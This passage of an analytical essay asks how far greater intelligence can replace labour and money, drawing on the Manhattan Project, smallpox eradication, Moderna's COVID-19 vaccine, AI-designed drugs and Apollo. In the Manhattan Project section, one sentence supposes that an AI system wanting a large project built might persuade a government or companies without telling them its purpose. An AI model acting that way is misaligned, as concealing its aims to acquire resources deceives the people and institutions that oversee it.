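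Mukunda also cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. In testimony to Congress in 1945, which Wellerstein quotes at greater length, Oppenheimer said he deplored the tendency of physicists, himself included, to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands. He said that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

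Oppenheimer was harsher before a Senate committee that autumn. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* quotes him as saying that what happened during the war "was not science" but a "ruthless exploitation of the known". But in *The fix we are in*, a speech to his Los Alamos colleagues that November, Oppenheimer (1945) said that scientists had played a large part in making the weapons.

Oppenheimer's testimony is good evidence that both the scientists and the industry were necessary. Mukunda's 4% is weaker evidence, because it measures the share of the cost that went to physicists and their laboratory, not how much they contributed to the result. It doesn't show what would have happened with better or worse physicists, and there was no second Los Alamos, with less able staff and the same factories, to compare with the first.

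Something close to a test came in 1944, when Los Alamos discovered that the simple design planned for both kinds of bomb would not work with plutonium. Hanford, the site that would produce the plutonium, was already under construction. The physicist John Manley recalled that the choice was to write off Hanford or find another way to make plutonium explode. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's wartime history, said that in mid-1944 no experimental result gave good reason to believe a plutonium bomb was possible. The laboratory, which cost $74 million, found another way and saved the $390 million investment in Hanford.

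The plants also required a great deal of thought. Engineers had to design processes that nobody had run on such a scale, and by the start of 1947 the project's patent office had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, from the treatment of ore onwards. Los Alamos, the Oak Ridge laboratories and other research together accounted for about 9% of the project's total spending. That figure leaves out the cost of the engineers who designed the plants, but it includes the half of Los Alamos's spending that went on plant.

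Secrecy has made this industrial thinking hard to see. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (2025) describes how the Smyth Report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, presented the bomb as an intellectual triumph of nuclear scientists. Wellerstein explains that the physics was easy to publish because physicists everywhere already knew much of it. The report left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how, which he considers the hard part. If he is right, the usual account exaggerates the importance of theory, but it also hides much of the intelligence the project used.

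Mukunda is right that none of this thinking would have produced a bomb without the plants, so intelligence alone is not enough. But his figures don't show how much a more intelligent group could have saved, and another of his examples suggests that the savings can be large. In 1903 Samuel Langley tried to build an aeroplane with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. The Wrights beat him with wind-tunnel tests of as many as 200 wing shapes and an insight from bicycles. Mukunda reasonably uses the story to show that intelligence needs quick feedback, but it also shows that a better method can make up for less money and a weaker engine.

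### What better thinking could have saved

Faster work at Los Alamos would have saved little time. The plants did not produce enough uranium-235 and plutonium for the first bombs until mid-1945, when the designs were nearly ready. Physicists who could think instantly would have finished early and waited for the material. The gain is even smaller than Amdahl's law would imply, because design and production went on at the same time.

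Better foresight could have saved much more money. In 1942 nobody knew which route would succeed, so the government paid for both uranium and plutonium, and for three methods of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235). A planner who had known that plutonium would work could have left out the three enrichment plants, which cost about $1 billion, or 53% of the total. The project would have needed far fewer workers, but the first test would probably not have come much sooner, because it had to wait for plutonium from Hanford.

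That foresight depended partly on experiment. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said that all the plans would have come to nothing if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. He called the values unpredictable. A much better theorist might have predicted some of them, but in the 1940s people had to measure them, and they had to produce plutonium before they could measure its properties.

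A better design could also produce more bombs from the same factories. After the test in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Los Alamos could rework the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb into several bombs of the newer type. Groves refused because it would have caused a delay. The proposal is direct evidence that an idea could replace some of the labour, since the other way to get more bombs was to run the plants for longer.

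Physicists might have discovered fission earlier. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that a heavy nucleus struck by neutrons might break into several large fragments. Few physicists took her seriously, and four years passed before anyone recognized fission in an experiment. Greater intelligence should shorten this kind of delay. An earlier discovery would not necessarily have brought the bomb forward by four years, because no government in 1934 was fighting the kind of war that later persuaded Roosevelt to pay for a bomb.

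### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain had the Frisch-Peierls memorandum before the United States had anything as good, but it was under attack and had little industry to spare. Its scientists joined the American project, and Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952. The development of penicillin was similar. In the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945), A. N. Richards, who had chaired the wartime Committee on Medical Research, said that Britain could not spare the facilities and manpower to develop the drug, whereas America had both. He thought that wartime production depended equally on Alexander Fleming's discovery and American resources.

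Historians differ on why Germany failed to build a bomb. Some stress scientific mistakes, including those of Werner Heisenberg, the country's best-known physicist. Others stress the army's decision that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and a few believe the physicists held back on purpose. Wellerstein thinks the Germans were not too far behind scientifically but never came close to an industrial programme, and that the lack of one matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

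That contrast between understanding and industry may be too sharp. According to Time, Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American scientific intelligence mission to Germany, told the Senate after the war that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away". Physicists who believed this would have had little reason to ask for a new industry, so an intellectual failure may partly explain Germany's lack of plants. Still, even a correct calculation might not have been enough. Germany was fighting on several fronts under heavy bombing, and its leaders would have had to divert labour and materials from weapons their armies were already using.

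The Soviet Union is a better test, because it got many of the ideas from others. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies passed on detailed information about the American work. After Hiroshima, Soviet leaders also knew for certain that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they built their plants. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, yet it was not tested until August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Soviets began with little uranium of their own and relied heavily on stocks captured in Germany and on mines in eastern Europe. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, which would be about the same share of the population as the American project used.

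The comparison is imperfect because the war had devastated the Soviet economy, Soviet physicists had to check the spies' reports in case they were false, and the 600,000 is a rough figure. But if stolen knowledge had replaced much of the labour, we would expect a smaller workforce or a faster project, and there is little sign of either. According to The New York Review of Books, no other country has matched the 28 months that the Americans took from the first Los Alamos conference to the test.

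The stolen knowledge saved the Soviet Union from some mistakes, but it was mostly about how to repeat what the Americans had done, which still required industrial plants, uranium and workers. An agent much more intelligent than the American and Soviet physicists might have found a method that needed less of all three.

### What later knowledge changed

The largest plant at Oak Ridge enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which used enormous amounts of electricity. After the war, engineers developed gas centrifuges, which do the same job with a few per cent of the energy. The Americans had tried centrifuges during the war but dropped them because of engineering problems. German and Austrian engineers held captive in the Soviet Union made much of the later progress, over several years of building and testing machines.

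The idea of the centrifuge was therefore available in 1942, and a cleverer team might have made it work in time. But the centrifuge's long development suggests that practical experience also mattered, and a team in a hurry had reason to choose methods it could scale up at once.

Later countries could also read in textbooks what Szilard and Frisch had to work out themselves. Even so, only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Many that could have done so decided against it. Those that tried still needed uranium, specialized equipment, people with practical experience and years of production, often while other governments restricted exports, sent inspectors or sabotaged their plants. The New York Review of Books cites Iran as a country that has worked for decades without testing a weapon. The Manhattan Project did not face this opposition, because a powerful state protected it and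 few outsiders knew that it existed. Later knowledge reduced the energy and labour needed to build a bomb, but opposition from other governments became a much greater obstacle.

### How a few scientists obtained the labour

None of the scientists who started the project owned a factory. Szilard had an idea and persuaded Einstein to sign a letter. Frisch and Peierls had a calculation, and Compton and Bush had reports and access to the president. Within a few years the United States had committed nearly $2 billion and hundreds of thousands of workers to a weapon that had never been built. This part of the bomb's history best supports the view that intelligence can obtain whatever else it needs.

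The scientists also had far fewer people to persuade than the size of the workforce suggests. The National Park Service notes that very few of the workers knew what they were making. They only had to accept a job, and managers replaced those who left. The government arranged the rest by hiring companies such as DuPont to build and run plants and using wartime powers to take the land for the three main sites, sometimes giving residents only 30 days to leave. An AI system that wanted a large project built might likewise have to convince only a government or a few rich companies, perhaps without telling them what the project was for.

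But the physicists' success depended heavily on circumstances. Einstein's signature carried weight because of the reputation he had earned over decades. Even so, the 1939 letter at first led to little more than a committee, and large-scale work began only after further calculations, encouraging experiments and America's entry into the war. The physicists' case persuaded officials largely because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

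In June 1945 Szilard and other project scientists tried again to persuade the government. Their Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations, before using it against Japan. The government rejected the idea and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard was no less intelligent than he had been in 1939, but he was now asking the government to hold back a weapon it had almost finished, rather than offering it one that it feared its enemy might build.

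## Vaccines against smallpox and COVID-19

A vaccine has to reach millions of people in many countries, most of whom have to agree to have it, whereas the physicists who wanted an atomic bomb had to persuade one government, which then hired everyone else. The vaccines against smallpox and COVID-19 both depended on good ideas. The smallpox vaccine took almost two centuries to wipe out the disease, while people began receiving the COVID-19 vaccine within a year of its design. These achievements aren't equal, since COVID-19 is still around, but in both cases we can separate the time spent on the idea from the time spent on everything else.

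### Why smallpox lasted 184 years after Jenner

In May 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Country people already believed that cowpox protected milkmaids from smallpox. In July Jenner tested the belief by inoculating Phipps with smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Jenner soon claimed that vaccination could end the disease. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared that smallpox had been eradicated.

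The idea spread quickly, but the vaccine was hard to transport. In 1803 a Spanish expedition carried the vaccine across the Atlantic in about twenty orphan boys, vaccinating two at a time so that there was always a fresh sore to take vaccine from. Later producers grew vaccine on the skin of calves, but the liquid spoiled in the heat. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign, vaccinations often failed in warm climates, and many governments couldn't sustain a programme. Tens of millions of people caught smallpox in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and at least a fifth of them died.

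Scientists developed a heat-stable smallpox vaccine in the 1920s, but it was too difficult to produce for wide use. In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in England worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine on a large scale. His product survived more than a month at 100°F (38°C), according to a 2013 article from the medical publisher Healio. North America, Europe and the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox with the fragile liquid vaccine because they had temperate climates and adequate health services. Collier's work mattered most in hot countries with few refrigerators.

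A good vaccine and a formal agreement weren't enough to eradicate smallpox. In 1959, when 60% of the world's population lived where the disease was endemic, the World Health Assembly voted unanimously for global eradication but provided no dedicated funding. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on smallpox. That year, the Assembly approved $2.4 million a year and set a goal of eradicating the disease within ten years.

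The intensified campaign began in January 1967. That year 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox in the 31 countries where it was endemic, and 1.5 to 2 million probably died. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff on the campaign, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, but they guided as many as 150,000 workers at a time in more than 50 countries. They couldn't order any government to take part. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

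The campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or roughly $300 million in all, of which about a third was international aid. These figures are incomplete because much of the help came as goods rather than cash. Still, developing countries had already been spending an estimated $50 million a year on smallpox vaccination without ending the disease, so how they spent the money mattered a great deal.

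### How better methods reduced the work

One improvement was the bifurcated needle, which came into use in 1968 and holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a thousand needles cost $5, workers could sterilize and reuse them, and a villager could learn the technique in 10 to 15 minutes. A vial that was enough for 20 to 25 people with the old method could now vaccinate four or five times as many. Vaccinators wasted some vaccine in practice, so the real saving was smaller, but the needle reduced the need for both vaccine and skilled labour.

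Researchers also shortened a test whose length had seemed fixed. Laboratories used to keep each batch of smallpox vaccine at 37°C for four weeks to check that it stayed potent. In 1969, researchers found that any batch still potent after an hour at 100°C would also pass the four-week test, so the one-hour test was enough.

The largest saving came from surveillance with containment: finding cases quickly, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. WHO's original plan also included mass vaccination of at least 80% of the population. But smallpox patients were infectious only once they had a rash, and most infected very few people, all close contacts. With about two weeks between one case and the next, a single chain of infection produced 25 to 50 cases a year. So a country with 500 cases a year had no more than 10 to 20 chains, which health workers could break without vaccinating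 everyone.

Smallpox kept spreading in India, Indonesia and Pakistan even though more than three quarters of people were already at least partly immune. Transmission stopped mainly because reporting and containment improved. This is good evidence that a better method can replace labour, though mass vaccination also helped greatly in places such as Brazil and Afghanistan.

The English town of Leicester controlled smallpox in the late nineteenth century by isolating patients and their contacts, so cleverer planners might have used containment globally much sooner. But persuading others to adopt the method was harder than thinking of it. A. R. Rao stopped transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968 but couldn't get other states to copy him, and India didn't adopt the strategy nationally until 1973. Even then, the work required vehicles that took 12 to 18 months to arrive and tens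 of thousands of people to search villages.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, villagers could easily recognize its rash, and one attack gave almost lifelong immunity. Better planning would not have given other diseases these features.

### Moderna's vaccine in 2020

COVID-19 vaccines show how short the design stage can be. The biotechnology company Moderna worked with the US National Institutes of Health on a vaccine made of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine gets human cells to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognize it. The table's dates for the early steps come from Moderna and appear in Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*.

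| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | |
| 13 January | Scientists finalize the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 25 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 17 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 21 |
| 27 July | The large Phase 3 trial begins | 133 |
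| 30 November | Moderna reports its main result and applies for authorization | 126 |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes emergency use | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so *p* in Amdahl's law is about 0.006. An infinitely fast thinker who designed the vaccine instantly but changed nothing else would have made the whole process only 1.006 times as fast, and the vaccine would have arrived two days earlier, on 16 December.

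Manufacturing took up some of the other 340 days. Moderna took 42 days to make and test the first batch. Making hundreds of millions of doses took much longer, but this happened alongside the trials, so it hardly affected the date of authorization. It did affect how many people could get the vaccine afterwards.

Waiting for the body to respond to the vaccine took up more of the time. Participants received two doses 28 days apart, and the Phase 3 trial counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose, or 42 days after the first. Before that trial could start, Moderna also needed antibody and safety results from the smaller Phase 1 trial, a safety report from Phase 2, and animal studies showing that the vaccine protected against infection and didn't make the disease worse. Moderna (2020) listed these requirements in slides for US health officials.

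Then the researchers had to wait for participants to fall ill. About 30,000 people took part, and half received a placebo. If 0.3% of the placebo group fell ill each month, there would be 45 cases a month, and reaching 90 would take two months. Doubling the number of participants would halve the wait. A worse epidemic would also shorten it, and the American outbreak did grow quickly that autumn.

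The more effective a vaccine is, the fewer cases a trial needs to show that it works. At the first analysis, on 16 November, there were 90 cases in the placebo group and 5 among the vaccinated. If the vaccine had prevented only 30% of cases, the same 95 cases would have split roughly 56 to 39. A useless vaccine would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so investigators would have had to wait for many more infections. Good vaccine design therefore saved time in the trial as well as in the laboratory, an effect that a simple application of Amdahl's law leaves out.

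Regulation alone accounts for fairly little of the time. The FDA's review took 18 days, and its requirement of two months' safety follow-up for half the participants probably delayed the application by about two weeks. Regulators also required the earlier trials, but for biological reasons, since nobody could reliably predict how a new vaccine would behave in people.

### The research before 2020

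The two days of design depended on decades of work. In 1990 researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice made their muscles produce new proteins. But foreign mRNA provoked inflammation, and enzymes quickly destroyed it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation. Other scientists developed tiny fat particles to carry mRNA into cells. Researchers studying related viruses had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which leads the body to make better antibodies. The vaccine's designers could apply this knowledge almost directly in January 2020.

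Moderna had also tested vaccines before COVID-19. Its first vaccine trial, planned for 201 participants, began in December 2015 and tested a vaccine against a strain of bird flu, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Moderna*. By 2019 it had early results for vaccines against several other viruses.

Extra intelligence might have achieved much more in the three decades before 2020 than in 2020 itself. Karikó struggled for years to get grants, and her university demoted her in 1995. Better judgement by funders might have brought mRNA vaccines forward by years. A cleverer scientist might also have found the chemical change sooner, but would still have had to test it in cells and animals.

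### Which delays were choices

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Jenner did this to eight-year-old James Phipps and had his answer within about seven weeks, though no modern ethics committee would allow it with a child that age. On Moderna's schedule, a challenge trial would take about nine weeks, with six for the vaccine and about three to watch for infection.

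Some scientists proposed trials that would deliberately infect volunteers in spring 2020, and thousands of people offered to take part. Governments mostly hesitated because there was no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. British researchers infected the first volunteers only in March 2021, after preparing the virus and recruiting healthy young adults. An earlier start might have saved a few months, but a small trial in young people would have provided little evidence about protection for the elderly or rare side effects. Even the 30,000-person trial was too small to detect the heart inflammation that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause, mostly in young men.

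Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months and says two months would arguably have been right. He seems to count from the first human dose, which would put approval in mid-May 2020. At that point Moderna had measured virus-blocking antibodies in only eight volunteers. Approval then would have been a reasonable gamble if one thinks the deaths from waiting outweighed the risk. The vaccine did turn out to work, but nobody knew that in May, and two months isn't enough time to find out without deliberately infecting people.

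Governments were more willing to risk money. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, agreed in January to pay for the first batch of Moderna's vaccine, before anyone had tested it on people. In August the US government ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, months before the Phase 3 result. It placed similar orders with other companies because it didn't know which vaccines would succeed. As with the several routes to bomb material, predicting this correctly would have saved a lot of money but perhaps little time.

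Through these advance purchases, rich countries had also reserved most of the early doses. By early 2022, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine, compared with more than seven in ten in rich ones. Moderna's vaccine also had to stay frozen during transport, which made it hard to use in the places where freeze-drying had made smallpox vaccine practical. Better technology might remove the need for freezers, but governments would still choose whom to supply first.

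Some people refused COVID-19 vaccines even when doses were free and plentiful. In American surveys during 2021, roughly one adult in seven said they would definitely not get vaccinated. People had refused smallpox vaccination too, and force often made things worse. When Indian authorities tried to fine people who refused, the cases dragged on in court, and the public seemed no more willing to be vaccinated. When officials forced patients into hospital, families hid sick relatives. Coercion did work in some crowded refugee camps, where people had to accept vaccination before they got food, but few governments have that much control over their populations.

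### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei thinks that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one discovery a year, such as CRISPR, that lets scientists measure or alter living things in new ways. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

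He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that others had ignored, so money wasn't the main limit. Most don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He imagines these systems as biologists who plan experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out, not just as tools for analyzing data.

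The case that some discoveries came late is strong, and the history of mRNA supports it. The other evidence is harder to interpret. Scientists who make one great discovery usually get more money, better students and more attention, which would help them make another even if the first had been partly luck. And looking only at small projects that succeeded leaves out the many that found nothing.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of trial and error. But he expects human trials to speed up. He thinks they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes many patients. Drugs with large effects could go through the whole process in about a year, and many could do so at once.

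In his column in The Korea Times, Mukunda replies that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He accepts that intelligence may "improve your hit rate" but thinks it can't avoid the wait. Even with the wait, a better hit rate could produce many more drugs. Only about 12% of drug candidates that enter trials win approval, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, so companies test roughly eight for every success. If half succeeded, they would need to test only two. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same number of trials could yield four times as many drugs.

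In Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a biologist responds that Amodei's forecast requires faster experiments and better data. Some diseases limit how fast experiments can go. Trials of osteoporosis drugs typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because bones weaken slowly and most participants won't break one in any given year. A smarter trial designer might find an early sign, such as a change on a bone scan, that reliably predicts fractures. But confirming that the sign is reliable requires long trials or existing data from them.

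### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda has submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients and expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

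Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports results from the two main trials of zasocitinib for psoriasis. After 16 weeks, psoriasis had improved by at least 90% in 61% and 52% of patients on the drug, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on an older pill, apremilast. In a later trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a drug that acts on the same protein.

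It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Other companies had already shown that blocking the drug's target helps patients. The computational methods helped find a better molecule for a known purpose, which is useful but easier than working out what causes a disease.

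Zasocitinib is also evidence against Amodei's explanation for why trials are slow. With a difference as large as 55% versus 5%, a trial of 40 patients would nearly always have shown that the drug worked. Finding out whether it is safe takes many more patients. If a side effect occurs in one person in a thousand, 3,000 people must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Better drug design may make such effects rarer, but without a very good model of the human body, researchers would still have to test for them in people.

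Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a stronger test of AI because AI both identified its target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that Insilico went from a target to a candidate in 18 months, where traditional methods would have taken three to four years. In a trial of 71 patients, lung function improved more at higher doses. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works.

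Phase 3 began in September 2026. It will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Insilico chose the candidate in early 2021, so testing will have taken about nine years. Adding the 18 months of discovery brings the total to 10.5 years, compared with 12 to 13 if discovery had gone at the usual speed. AI cut discovery time by at least half, but made the whole process at most about 1.24 times as fast.

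Evidence on the success rates of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, which is about the usual rate. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable figure from 2026, with 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advancing from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. Both figures are based on few drugs, and whether a drug advances is partly the company's decision. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes one of the failures, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial.

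Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, says AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models in chemistry, gives a more basic reason. He says there are good models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

Some companies are trying to predict trial results by simulation. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates how virtual patients would respond to a drug, and in July 2026 it sent Reuters predictions for several real trials. It was right about five of the first six. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. If such predictions became reliable, companies could drop bad drugs before spending years testing them. Intelligence would then reduce the need for trials, much as containing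 smallpox outbreaks reduced the need for mass vaccination.

Amodei's forecast concerns AI systems that can do nearly all of a biologist's work, so none of these results refutes it. The drugs now in late trials came from much narrower tools, some more than five years old. When rentosertib's trial ends in 2029, the AI that designed it will be about a decade out of date.

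## The Moon landings

Drug developers have no reliable model of a patient, but rocket designers have an exact equation for their central problem, which is how much propellant a rocket needs to reach a given speed. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published it in 1903. The equation applied to Apollo, the American programme that first landed people on the Moon in July 1969, but its engineers found a way to greatly reduce the propellant it needed.

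### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. When it throws out a small mass of gas, m, at speed v, conservation of momentum means that the remaining rocket, with mass M, gains a speed of v × m / M. The gain is small at launch, when M is large, because most of what the engines are pushing is propellant for later. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* adds up these gains over the whole burn to get

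change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction in brackets is the mass ratio, which grows exponentially with the speed required.

A rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach low orbit, of which about 7.8 km/s is orbital speed and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance. Shortt (2017) explains that propellant burned during the vertical climb adds little useful speed, so a rocket tilts towards the horizontal as soon as it can. With an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s, typical of kerosene, the mass ratio is e^(9.4/3.0), or about 23, and propellant makes up 96% of the rocket's mass at launch. Hydrogen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, which cuts the mass ratio to about 8.5 and the propellant to 88%.

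The equation holds for any craft that moves by throwing out material it carries, so no planner can escape it. Amodei thinks intelligence can't get around physical limits of this kind. A planner can only change the numbers that go into the equation, and chemistry limits the exhaust speed. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, the astronaut Don Pettit writes that once engineers have picked one of the few available fuels, Earth's gravity determines how much of it they need.

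Engineers can, however, discard parts of a rocket once it no longer needs them. Suppose that tanks and engines make up 6% of a kerosene rocket's mass at launch. The equation leaves only 4.4% for everything except propellant, so the rocket can't reach orbit even with no payload. If engineers split it into two stages that each supply half the speed, each stage needs a mass ratio of 4.8, which leaves 20.9% of the starting mass when its propellant is gone. The rocket drops the first stage's empty tanks and engines, again 6%, and the other 14.9% carries on. After the second stage has done the same, the payload is 14.9% of 14.9%, or 2.2% of the launch mass. A 1,000-tonne rocket with the same fuel and materials can now put 22 tonnes into orbit, though the other 978 tonnes are still propellant and discarded metal.

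### Leaving the return ship in orbit

In the early 1960s NASA considered three ways of landing people on the Moon, according to The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous*. Direct ascent meant landing a whole rocket stage there, fully fuelled for the trip home. Earth orbit rendezvous also meant landing a large ship, but one assembled in Earth orbit. With lunar orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took astronauts to the surface and back.

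A rough calculation shows why a small lander is attractive. Suppose the ship that takes the crew home weighs 10 tonnes, including its heat shield, and the exhaust speed is 3.0 km/s. The ship needs another 3.5 tonnes of propellant to leave lunar orbit for Earth. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes about 3.7 km/s, so every tonne that makes the round trip needs 2.5 tonnes of propellant. Taking all 13.5 tonnes down therefore means bringing 47 tonnes to lunar orbit. If the crew go down in a three-tonne cabin and leave the ship in orbit, 24 tonnes is enough. These figures ignore the weight of tanks and engines, but the saving of about half is realistic. A lighter spacecraft also needs a smaller rocket to launch it from Earth. The Saturn V that launched Apollo weighed about 3,000 tonnes and could send about 45 tonnes towards the Moon, so each tonne saved on the spacecraft reduced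 the launch weight needed by more than 60 tonnes.

Hansen (1995), in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, traces how the idea reached NASA. In early 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, calculated that leaving the return ship in orbit could save at least half of the mission's total weight. The sums weren't difficult, and Michael and his colleagues had taught themselves orbital mechanics from a 1914 textbook, the only helpful one he could find in Langley's library. The same morning he first presented his figures, visitors from the aerospace company Vought presented the same idea in a briefing. Yuri Kondratyuk had already described it in Russia in 1916, and H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948, though the Langley engineers said they knew of neither.

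At least four people or teams had therefore thought of lunar orbit rendezvous independently, which suggests that having the idea was much easier than getting NASA to adopt it. John Houbolt, a rendezvous specialist at Langley, campaigned for it throughout 1961 and into 1962. His opponents reasonably worried that the lander might fail to reach the main ship at the Moon, leaving its crew to die there. Nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together, even in Earth orbit. The group designing NASA's crewed spacecraft was sceptical at first, while the rocket engineers under Wernher von Braun preferred to assemble the ship in Earth orbit.

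Alessi's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* recounts that Houbolt's committee issued a two-volume report in October 1961 that stressed the "marked reduction in escape weight". About two weeks later Houbolt wrote directly to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, bypassing several managers. Alessi considers this letter one of the most professionally risky documents in NASA's history. Von Braun came round to lunar orbit rendezvous in June 1962, and NASA announced in July that it had chosen the method.

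That was more than 13 months after President Kennedy had asked Congress to commit the country to a landing by the end of the decade. NASA couldn't order the lander until it had made the decision, and the lander was one of the last major parts to be ready. Apollo 8 flew to the Moon without one in December 1968. Quicker agreement might therefore have brought the landing forward by some months. An agent much better than Houbolt at persuading people could perhaps have saved that time, but one better only at orbital mechanics would have had little to add.

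### Apollo's cost and workforce

Even with the lighter spacecraft, the project was enormous. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 prices up to the first landing. Its annual funding rose tenfold within a few years and peaked at about $42 billion. In 1966, NASA received about 4.4% of the federal budget and spent more than half of that on Apollo.

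NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) gives the usual figure of 400,000 for everyone who worked on the landing. Most of them worked for the more than 20,000 companies and universities that took part. The total was about three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion in the prices of the time. Dreier's accounts class 80% of this as direct research and development, and the rest as facilities, tracking and overhead. "Research and development" here includes building the rockets and spacecraft, so its share of the budget is a poor measure of how much of the work was thinking. Judging Apollo by budget shares, as Mukunda did with the atomic bomb, could therefore overstate the role of thinking.

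The United States also spent $0.9 billion on robotic missions to the Moon and $1.3 billion on Gemini, a programme of two-person flights in Earth orbit. Together these made up about 8% of spending on the whole lunar effort. Both programmes answered questions that planners couldn't settle without flying missions. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface, until the robotic lander Surveyor 1 landed in June 1966 without sinking. Gemini crews showed in December 1965 that they could bring two spacecraft together, which lunar orbit rendezvous depended on.

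### Coordination, testing and the Apollo 1 fire

The Saturn V and its spacecraft had millions of parts from thousands of suppliers, and a change to one part could cause trouble in another. If one company made a pump heavier, another might have to strengthen the frame that held it, and a third might have to save the extra weight elsewhere. NASA dealt with this using systems management, a set of methods from the US Air Force's missile programmes. Companies whose parts had to fit together signed documents that fixed the dimensions, voltages and loads where the parts met. After that, nobody could change a part until engineers had worked out the effects on everything around it and a board had approved the change.

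The historian Stephen Johnson compares Apollo with Europa, a rocket that several European countries built in the 1960s. Britain made the first stage, France the second and Germany the third, but no central manager had much authority over them. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Johnson attributes much of the difference to systems management, though Europe also spent far less than the United States.

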